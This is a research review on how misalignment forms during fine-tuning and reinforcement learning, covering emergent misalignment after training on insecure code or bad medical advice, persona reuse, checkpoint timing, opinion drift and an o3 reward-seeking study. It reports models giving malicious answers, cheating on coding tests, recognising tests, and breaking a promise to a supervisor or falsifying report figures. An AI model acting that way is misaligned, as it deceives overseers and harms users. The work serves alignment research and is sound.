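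More capacity weakened the broad effect. As the rank rose from 1 to 64, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3%. Drake and Eberstadt propose that a method with little capacity cannot easily build a circuit just for insecure code, so it uses the existing persona as a shortcut. Full fine-tuning has room for a dedicated circuit and seems to build one directly, since they found no broad misalignment at any checkpoint they tested. On this reading, the selection account is right about low-capacity training, and the new-circuit account is right about full fine-tuning.

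Full fine-tuning can still cause broad misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned. Other researchers also found broad misalignment after fully fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that some training data are already close to broad misalignment in the model's representations, so training on them leads to broad misalignment with any fine-tuning method. They could not measure this closeness in GPT-4o.

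Some evidence of reuse comes from a larger model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering with an honesty direction from the original model lowered the rate to 20–25%, so the direction still worked after fine-tuning. But steering also raised the score on an honesty test well above the original model's, so it may have made the model more honest in general without undoing the specific change from fine-tuning.

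Separate habits are a less likely explanation for the next result. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters, and some of the characters' traits transferred to the Assistant. The stories gave the models no practice at answering users as the Assistant, so a habit tied to chat could not have developed in the usual way. The stories also gave no direct evidence about the Assistant's character, so the strict Bayesian version of selection has trouble explaining the transfer. It is easier to explain if models use shared representations for human characters and the Assistant.

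However, a single shared "bad character" is probably too simple an explanation. Drake and Eberstadt compared the misaligned personas produced by training on code, medical, financial and sports data. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated personas look alike. Correcting for this reduced the cosine similarity between the financial and sports personas from 0.57 to 0.04. The code and medical personas had the highest corrected similarity, at 0.27. These results fit several largely separate personas better than a single one that training strengthens or weakens.

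Researchers find reused structure more easily than new structure, which is another reason for caution. Marks and colleagues call this a possible streetlight effect, because representations that come from human text may be easier to interpret than ones that post-training builds from scratch. A study that starts from known traits such as evil or sycophancy would probably miss a goal with no familiar name.

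### How steady change can look like an event

Even if a disposition strengthens at a constant rate, a graph of behaviour can suggest that it formed suddenly. Suppose a model can either report its own mistake or hide it, and the log-odds of hiding it, z, rise evenly from −6 to 6 over 1,000 training steps. The probability of hiding it, p, then rises from about 0.25% to about 99.75%. It reaches 10% when z = −2.2 and 90% when z = 2.2. Since z rises by 0.012 per step, p takes about 4.4/0.012, or 366, steps to go from 10% to 90%. About 80% of the change in p therefore happens in about 37% of the run.

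The way the model chooses its answers matters too. If it always takes the likelier action, it reports every mistake up to step 500 and hides every mistake after that. A test that looks for at least one hidden mistake in ten independent attempts gives a third result:

| Test | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, with the action chosen at random according to p | Step 317 | Step 500 | Step 683 |
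| At least one hidden mistake in ten attempts | Step 121 | Step 280 | Step 387 |
| The likelier action every time | Step 500 | Step 500 | Step 500 |

All three rows describe the same underlying change. Widely spaced checkpoints can make it look even sharper. A developer who saved the model only at steps 300 and 700 would see the single-attempt rate go from 8% to 92%, with no measurements in between.

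Situations also differ. Suppose the model always takes the likelier action, but the log-odds start up to 3 higher in some situations and up to 3 lower in others. The first situation then switches at step 250 and the last at step 750. If the situations are spread evenly across this range, the share that have switched rises in a straight line over those 500 steps, even though each one switches suddenly. A sudden change in one situation therefore doesn't show that the model's character changed suddenly.

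Plotting the log-odds would show the steady rise, but rare behaviour is hard to measure by sampling. At a rate of 0.25%, 100 attempts have a 78% chance of including no hidden mistakes. Reading the model's probabilities for fixed answers avoids this problem.

Nadaf similarly measured how much probability a model gave to prepared misaligned answers compared with aligned ones. The direction of the first training update predicted fairly well which prompts would later move most towards the misaligned answer (a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80). By step 20 the relation was already as steep as at step 375, so there was no sign of a long plateau. However, much of what the first update predicted was how easily each prompt's answer would move under any fine-tuning, even on the harmless version of the data. The result is therefore stronger evidence that change starts immediately than that a bad disposition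 starts to form immediately.

### Two goals that fit the same training

Behaviour during training may not reveal which goal a model has. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, both goals lead to the same actions and the same reward.

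If the grader always rewards what the developers intend, a language model that does what they intend behaves identically to one that does whatever it believes the grader rewards. More examples of the same kind cannot distinguish the two. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues train copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, then compare what the copies do.

In the Bayesian terms used earlier, every training example has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two goals, so it adds nothing to the log-odds. Something other than the reward must determine which goal the model learns, such as the random starting weights or a bias towards simpler solutions. The free energy formula for RL likewise favours the simpler of two policies that earn the same reward, however many episodes there are.

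So the date on which a goal "formed" depends on the test. Suppose researchers move the coin and count the agent as coin-seeking once it goes for the coin more often than it runs right. In one test the coin lies just off the usual path, and in another it lies far to the left, where the log-odds of going for it are lower by 3. If the log-odds rise by 0.012 per training step in both tests, the agent passes the second test 250 steps after the first. There is no more reason to say that the agent came to want the coin on one date than on the other.

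The answer may also depend on the type of task. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might rely on its sense of what pleases users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its RL training. They therefore treat a model as reward-seeking only over a specified range of inputs. This fits the habits account, but a single persona that behaves differently in different settings could produce the same pattern.

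The difference between goals is still real. Two models may behave identically throughout training while using different internal mechanisms, and in either model one mechanism could suddenly replace the other. Neither the reward nor behaviour on the training tasks would reveal the replacement. To detect it, researchers would need to test the model where the goals conflict or know what each mechanism looks like inside the network.

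### How discrete could formation be?

Goals that need several new parts are the best case for discrete formation. To seek reward in Højmark and colleagues' sense, a model must represent its grader, form a belief about what the grader rewards, and act on that belief. Each part is of little use for this without the others, and the same condition produced the long plateau and quick rise in the two-number example. Because the strategy works in many environments, completing it could change behaviour in all of them at around the same time, much as induction heads improved many predictions at once.

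Marks and colleagues describe another possibility, which they call a router. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, it might learn a simple mechanism that switches between personas until one holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas had that goal. The router could be small and new, and might form quickly. A monitor that tracked the usual persona directions could miss it, since each persona would look normal while active.

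The argument for gradual formation is that most of the parts of a value or goal already exist in the model. A model that has read about exams, teachers and cheating can represent someone who works for the grade, and training may only have to strengthen its use of that representation, with hardly any plateau. In the persona studies, traits developed at different times, the directions representing them kept changing throughout pre-training, and different kinds of bad data produced personas that only partly overlapped.

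For familiar traits such as malice or sycophancy, the evidence favours a gradual process in which training strengthens and recombines structure the model already has. The evidence is weaker for goals that arise in long RL runs, because the persona studies used traits that are common in human text and fairly short fine-tuning runs. Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training runs to give models more opportunity to develop goals that do not belong to any persona.

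A more direct test would measure the log-odds of a behaviour at closely spaced checkpoints in many situations, including some where the candidate goals conflict. If training is selecting one persona, the log-odds should shift together in most situations from the start. If it is building separate habits, they should shift at different times. If a new circuit is forming, the log-odds should stay nearly flat and then bend upwards in many situations at once, and copying the new components into an earlier checkpoint should reproduce the change.

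## What happens, checkpoint by checkpoint, when fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned?

When researchers test a model every few steps while it trains on bad examples, they usually find that it learns the examples first and becomes broadly misaligned later. The delay can last from a few steps to most of the run, and it depends heavily on the subject of the training data. Misalignment can rise very quickly once it starts, but nobody has found an internal event that reliably marks the start.

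Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the same effect after reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and in models that never had safety training.

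Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly misaligned is probably the most convenient case for studying how a disposition forms. The new behaviour is broad, researchers can produce it on demand, and a run may last only a few dozen steps, so they can save and test the model many times during training.

### With insecure code, the task comes first

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 coding examples. They trained each model separately on insecure code and on secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed. To test for misalignment, they had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, three times each, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote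 that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

Schreiber and Goldstein counted a run as misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. This is a sensible precaution, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also lower alignment scores. By this standard, two models became misaligned with both seeds and three more with one seed. For each of these seven runs, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint without a significant difference:

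| Model | Last checkpoint without significant misalignment (of 40 steps) | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by that point, and in five of the seven runs they had learned at least 90%. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task, and that developers can mostly avoid it by stopping early. They report saving a checkpoint every five steps, but the steps in the table are all multiples of four, so the timings are only accurate to within about five steps.

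The 93% figure probably overstates the delay, because any amount of task learning counts, while misalignment counts only once it is statistically significant. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base finished 1.34 points worse than its secure counterpart with the first seed, which did not count as significant, and 2.29 points worse with the second. The second run could therefore have had more than half of its final misalignment at step 36 without it counting as significant.

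Some of the "safe" models were already partly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein tested early-stopped models with system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that described the model as malicious, evil or a writer of insecure code. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the model trained on secure code. Stopping early worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1, which gave misaligned completions 45% of the time under the "evil" prompt, compared with 74% after full training and 36% after training on secure code.

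When misalignment appears to begin also depends on the test. The researchers also used TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and found a significant decline in 13 runs instead of seven. In the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run that passed the sentence test until step 36, at the end of the run, truthfulness was already declining after step 3, when the model had learned only 6% of the task.

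### With medical advice, misalignment starts almost at once

When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned. Eleven had a safe checkpoint, but it came between steps 1 and 4, when the training loss had completed only 39% of its fall on average. No model completed 90% of the fall before becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that reckless medical advice is already about harming people, as are many of the test sentences, so some of what the test detects is the trained task itself, which takes little generalisation.

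In the workshop study *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested a model much more often during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data, using a normal, a mildly bad and a strongly bad version of each. They tested it every two steps, which gave them 210 to 281 checkpoints per run. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for fabrication (invented or ungrounded claims) and for malice (an intention to harm or manipulate).

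In the bad medical runs, fabrication began to rise at step 2 and malice at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, malice had reached 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one.

These step numbers are hard to compare with those of Schreiber and Goldstein, whose models saw 128 examples per step. If Park and colleagues' runs were single passes over their data, their model saw only about 18 examples per step. Counting examples instead of steps gives a more consistent picture:

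| Training data | Study | Onset of misalignment | Bad examples seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Schreiber and Goldstein | After steps 8 to 36 | About 1,000 to 4,600 |
| Medical advice | Schreiber and Goldstein | After steps 1 to 4 | About 130 to 510 |
| Medical advice | Park and colleagues | Steps 14 to 16 | About 250 to 280 |

The two studies' results on medical advice agree rather well, even though the studies used different models and tests. Most of the apparent conflict between "early" and "late" misalignment comes from comparing fine-tuning on medical advice with fine-tuning on code.

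They also roughly agree on the order of events. A model trained on bad medical answers is learning to make false medical claims, so the early rise in fabrication is largely the model learning its task. Malice departs further from the training data and appears a little later.

Malicious traits emerge after fabrication, though how long after is less clear than Park and colleagues suggest. *Emergent Misalignment* states in its abstract that fabrication spikes about 18 to 22 checkpoints earlier, or 36 to 44 steps. But the two onsets are only six to seven checkpoints apart, or 12 to 14 steps. The longer figure may be the gap between the peaks of the two scores. Fabrication peaked between checkpoints 10 and 30 and malice between checkpoints 15 and 40, so the gap could be that long in some runs. A developer who hopes to intervene after seeing fabrication should plan for the shorter gap, since malice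 was already high by step 20.

Park and colleagues date the onset of malice in mathematics to steps 160 to 186, but this later onset marks a barely measurable change. The malice score stayed below 0.75 out of 100, and they report in the abstract that malicious behaviour did not emerge. Fabrication rose above 60 in the same domain, so a large rise in fabrication does not always lead to malice.

### How sudden is the rise?

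In the strong medical run, malice reached 47 within about three checkpoints of its onset, or roughly 1% of training. This is abrupt, although the abstract describes misalignment as evolving gradually.

The log-odds of a malicious answer probably rose faster as training went on, rather than at a steady pace. Suppose that the malice score is roughly the percentage of malicious answers, and that it was 1 at step 15. The log-odds then rose from −4.6 to about −0.1 by step 20, or 0.9 per step. If they had risen at that pace from the start, the initial chance of a malicious answer would have been about one in 70 million, which is hard to believe.

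That could still happen without a new mechanism forming. Developers often start fine-tuning with a warm-up, in which weight updates begin very small and grow over the first steps. If the updates grew in proportion to the step number over the first 20 steps, the same calculation would give an initial chance of about 3 in 100,000, which is quite plausible. So the jump could come partly from the training schedule. Repeating the run with a different warm-up would test this.

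Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, avoided the problem of step size by comparing misalignment with the training loss. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several kinds of bad data. In most cases misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, with each halving of the loss adding roughly the same amount. Misalignment fluctuated to some extent but showed no general sign of a threshold. The rise can still look sudden over time, however, because the loss itself may fall quickly. When they fine-tuned Phi-4 on risky financial advice, the loss dropped fast and then levelled off.

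*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also examines whether a model can learn the bad data without becoming broadly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues compared 29 learning schedules, which vary how the size of the updates changes during training, on one model and one dataset. No schedule gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. With only 24 test questions, one run appeared to score 16 or 17 points out of 100 higher on alignment than another run with higher loss. With 200 or more questions, the largest such difference was between 1.5 and about 4 points, so most of the apparent exceptions were noise.

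This seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, who found checkpoints that had learned the task without becoming misaligned. Both results can be true if the task score reaches its maximum while the loss is still falling. A model that already writes insecure code every time can still lower its loss by assigning that code a higher probability.

For example, suppose the log-odds of writing insecure code rise steadily from −3 to 3 in the first eight steps, so the probability goes from 5% to 95%. Suppose also that the log-odds of a misaligned answer to an unrelated question start at −6 and rise a third as fast. At step 8, only 1.8% of those answers are misaligned, so average scores on a test would hardly change. The rate reaches 10% at about step 15 and 50% at step 24. Misalignment appears to start after the model has learned the task, even though both tendencies have grown steadily since the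 first step.

A result from GPT-4o is consistent with this pattern. Schreiber and Goldstein could not obtain its intermediate checkpoints, so they reduced the total amount of training by cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task, but the alignment gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. This suggests that the model needs less training to learn the task than to become broadly misaligned.

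The example also implies that the model's answers to different questions should change at different times, depending on how strongly the training data affect each answer. Zhang and colleagues found large differences between questions, and the original model's activations on a question predicted 20–50% of the variation in later alignment scores.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, linked these differences to the prompts' distance from the training data. They measured how far each of 822 real user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

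Li and colleagues argue that this rules out a complete switch to an evil persona, since prompting a model to act evil produces no such pattern. This is good evidence against a switch that affects every situation equally, but there could still be a shared persona that some prompts activate more strongly than others. Li and colleagues tested only finished models, so the timing of the change for each prompt is still unmeasured.

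### Small changes to the data matter a great deal

Li and colleagues also rewrote bad advice as code with the same content, and insecure code as advice. These changes of format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The format therefore matters almost as much as the content, which is hard to explain if the model simply infers from the content that it is playing a bad character.

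Zhang and colleagues built one dataset from the highest-voted answers on a public chemistry question-and-answer site and another from the lowest-voted. Both caused some broad misalignment, though the low-voted answers caused more. Because even the good answers caused some, part of the misalignment that researchers measure may be earlier safety training wearing off, which can happen whenever a model trains on something narrow. Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison with secure code removes much of this effect. Researchers who compare a fine-tuned model only with the original can't separate the loss of safety training from the effect of bad data.

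Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give the clearest example of a misleading result. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also tried the reverse order. They asked eight harmless questions 50 times each at every checkpoint they tested. The model became misaligned during the first risky phase, but its misalignment fell sharply after only about 40 safe examples. It then stayed aligned through the second risky phase, as if the safe training had protected it.

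The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again in the second risky phase, so its apparent immunity had come largely from the difference in length. A researcher who saw only the first set of curves might have concluded that the model had permanently entered a new state.

The same experiment tested two possible internal signs of the onset. One was the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push on the weights at each step. The other was a change of direction in the LoRA adapter (the added weights). For each checkpoint, the researchers took the vectors from the adapter's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later, and computed their cosine similarity. This is −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight line and 1 if it reverses direction.

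Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the adapter turned sharply as misalignment began. Rao and colleagues also saw a spike in both measures at about step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the model's behaviour. The adapter also turned repeatedly in later phases, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

This is a useful warning but not a decisive refutation. It comes from one model and mainly one dataset. Rao and colleagues compare graphs of adapter direction from runs with a very small adapter with misalignment scores from runs with a larger one. They report the same irregular pattern in both settings, but comparing the two measurements within a single run would be more convincing. Their result also concerns only these two general signals. Tracking directions for specific traits is a different method and may work better.

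The four studies suggest that misalignment starts within a few hundred examples if the training data resemble the behaviour being tested, and can take thousands if they don't. It generally grows as the model fits the bad data more closely. It can look abrupt over a few steps, but how abrupt it looks depends partly on the training schedule, the detection threshold and the choice of questions. None of the studies found strong evidence that a single internal transition creates the misaligned disposition.

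### How well does a short run represent frontier training?

These experiments are quite close to a realistic situation in which a company fine-tunes a finished chat model on a small, flawed dataset. They are a much less reliable guide to how a frontier model first acquires its values. Most of the models had already learned to behave as assistants, and persona structure from before fine-tuning may explain much of the rapid change. All four studies also used LoRA, which can favour broad misalignment over a narrow solution.

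The largest difference is the concentration of bad data. In the short runs, almost every example in the bad phase pushes the model in the same direction. If bad examples made up 1% of a larger dataset, a model would have to train on about 25,000 examples to cover the 250 that came before malice appeared in the medical run. Assuming the other 99% had no effect, the rise that took five steps would then take around 500, so what looked like a jump in the short run could be gradual in the longer one.

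The other 99% does, however, change where the misalignment appears. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate was 22.3%. Even with 5% insecure code, some misalignment appeared under such prompts.

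They call this conditional misalignment, and it can depend on ordinary cues. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

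*ContextLift* (2026) reproduced the pattern with other subjects. Mixing in general safety examples cut misaligned answers from 34–38% to between 1.9% and 5.6%. Adding one sentence that mentioned the subject of the bad data raised the rate to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine.

During a large run, checkpoint tests that use general questions might show no misalignment while a disposition grows in situations that resemble the bad data. Average misalignment could also change smoothly while results on some questions change abruptly. When Dubiński and colleagues increased the share of insecure code, average misalignment under the coding prompt rose steadily, but on some individual questions it appeared suddenly beyond a certain share, and on others it peaked and then declined. They compared finished models, so their results show how misalignment depends on the data mixture,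 not how it develops during training.

Frontier developers also rely heavily on RL. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used RL to train Llama-3.3-70B for 24 steps on coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about ways to cheat. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. The link between a narrow habit and a broad disposition therefore also appears when the model generates its own training data, though such a short run on one type of problem is far from a frontier run.

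In the same experiment, adding a prompt that described cheating as acceptable largely prevented the broader misalignment, even though the model still learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model this view beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating in a positive light. The model then described cheating more favourably, but after RL its overall misalignment scores were higher, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without this training. The effect of one stage of training can depend on an earlier stage in ways that developers do not expect, and they cannot observe this in a short run with a single stage.

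## Do values shift suddenly or gradually in post-training and reinforcement learning?

Both sudden and gradual shifts occur. A model's stated opinions can shift within the first tenth of supervised fine-tuning, whereas reward-seeking grew over a long RL run at OpenAI. Neither result rules out an abrupt change inside the model, because the opinion study looked only at answers and the reward-seeking study had at most four checkpoints. Steady selection could explain the growth of reward-seeking, but selection can also speed up suddenly.

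### Supervised fine-tuning sets opinions early

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked language models' opinions through post-training. They define a model's value on a topic as the mix of stances it takes when asked about it. They drew 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over the topic's 50 questions. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

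They summarise each curve with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's probability from the start to the end of a training phase. Drift time is the share of the phase that passes before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. On WildChat, the probability that Llama-3-3B gave a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training made three passes over the data, so most of this change took place in about the first quarter of the first pass. On Alpaca, the same model's probability of giving a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

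The models largely copied the stances in their data, though neither WildChat nor Alpaca was created to teach opinions. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

This change was fast, but no long plateau came before it. It looks more like the two-part example with one part already in place, where progress is fastest at the start. That makes sense, because a model that has read many arguments about immigration can already write any of the three kinds of answer. Some of the early change may also have come from the base model learning to answer questions at all, since careful, neutral replies are partly just how chatbots talk. The drift time can't separate these explanations because it records only when a curve came close to its extreme.

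### Preference training can strengthen, reverse or ignore what came before

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often train a model on pairs of answers in which people or another model preferred one. Bhatia and colleagues compared three methods for this. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate reward model on the pairs and then uses RL. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model as it was before this training. SimPO is similar to DPO but doesn't use the earlier model.

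They report minimal or no drift with two popular preference datasets, which fits some topics but not all. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, which is more than half the size of the largest change described above.

The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differ in style, such as length and tone, and take much the same stance. To see whether this explained the small drifts, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data the supportive answer was the preferred one, and in the other version it was the rejected one. The effect on Llama-3-3B's answers about immigration depended on the method:

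- With PPO, support changed by 0.00 in the first version and −0.02 in the second. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and the model drifted further when the researchers weakened this penalty.
- With DPO, support rose by 0.53 when the data favoured it. When the data favoured opposition, which the model had rarely expressed before, the model moved only partway.
- With SimPO, support rose by 0.15 when the data favoured it. SimPO stops pushing once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

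Preference training can therefore change a model's opinions considerably, but only if the data contain a clear difference in opinion and the method allows the model to change. It can also reverse shifts that occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. Before any DPO training, they could predict the changes it would cause fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.741) by using the model's activations to compare the preference data with the values. A shift that researchers can predict from the data and the existing model probably does not depend on a new circuit forming by chance partway through training.

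RL can then push a disposition back up. The forum post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* tracks how often Olmo models mention, while reasoning, that someone may be testing them. They did so about 1% of the time during pre-training. The rate rose substantially in supervised fine-tuning, collapsed in DPO and rose again in RL with verifiable rewards. It roughly doubled between two 32-billion-parameter versions that differed only in that one had about three more weeks of RL. Comparing only the base and final models would have missed the fall during DPO.

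### Measuring reward-seeking through beliefs about the grader

Opinions about immigration are easy to elicit. Reward-seeking is harder to measure, because it usually leads to the same behaviour as doing what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. Their method is called contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning:

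1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second world reverses the two preferences.
2. A language model turns each description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. For each authority's preference there are about 4,600 documents, with 10 million tokens in total. They describe what the authorities want but never how AI models respond, so that the model cannot learn the response by imitation.
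3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each world.
4. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each copy uses list comprehensions.

If R is the rate of list comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

gap = log-odds of R (grader wants comprehensions) − log-odds of R (grader wants loops)

For example, rates of 70% and 30% give a gap of about 1.7 in the grader's favour. If the copies follow the users instead, the gap is negative.

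Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning because a model might disbelieve such claims in a prompt or recognise them as a test. They found examples of models recognising the test, including one that chose the users' preferred style because it thought graders would reward it.

They put two authorities in conflict because an earlier version with only one had failed. In that version, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law favoured list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to follow EU law, and switched to comprehensions. A change in style after learning about the grader could similarly come from a wish to please users, if the model assumes that users want what the grader rewards. That explanation doesn't work when the documents state that users want the opposite.

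To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. The version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader rather than the users wanted them. On the other three sets of tasks, the method was also right for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader and other tests showed that the preference for users had not taken hold as firmly. This is plausible, but it means the method has not passed a clean test on a model that aims to please users, the kind developers would most like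 to have.

### The upward trend in o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws about code. The researchers tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

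On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three rivals. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This comparison is the best part of the study because if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, the other gaps should have grown too.

The trend was clear and nearly unbroken on the short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises. It was weaker on programming exercises and on coding tasks with ethical dilemmas, where some of the gaps may not have grown at all. Højmark and colleagues do not know why. The tasks with weaker trends may elicit less reward-seeking, or the models may recall the documents less often while doing them.

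Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment on honesty instead. In one world, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
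|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late gap is ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91), or about 4.2. Beliefs about the grader changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. With about 300 attempts per condition, sampling error is roughly ±0.35 for the early gap and ±0.5 for the late one, so it cannot explain the increase. These margins do not include variation from repeating the fine-tuning.

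The 87% figure is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke the promise before it was given any of the documents. The documents saying that the grader rewards completion therefore did not make it more dishonest, but those saying that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they mention honesty so often.

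In one transcript, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass. It made the promise and broke it. The difference between checkpoints also appeared in a second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying figures in a report. But the honesty experiment tested only conflicts between the grader and the leadership, so it lacks the control pairs that make the coding result convincing.

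### What two or four checkpoints can show

The log-odds gap could have taken almost any path from 0.75 to 4.2. It could have risen steadily, reaching about 2.5 halfway through, stayed at 0.75 for nine-tenths of the interval and then jumped, or risen above 4.2 and come back down. Even a steady rise could look sudden on a graph of the rate of broken promises, because rates change fastest in the middle of their range.

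The coding experiment has four checkpoints, so it provides a little more evidence. If a gap never falls and rises by the same amount in each of the three intervals, no single jump can account for more than a third of the total increase. A nearly unbroken rise on the short Python tasks is therefore evidence against one event creating the whole disposition at once, but it is still compatible with a few large jumps at different times. The main trend is also an average over 14 sets of tasks, so it would look smooth if the gap jumped on each set at a different time.

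More checkpoints would help, but applying the full design to 100 of them would require 3,600 fine-tuned models. Following a single conflict over a single feature would require only 200, though that conflict might not be representative.

### Other models and other signs

RL does not have to produce a trend like o3's. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that an attempt during an AI safety training course did not replicate the effect in Olmo 3. Olmo is useful for this test because its developers published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards.

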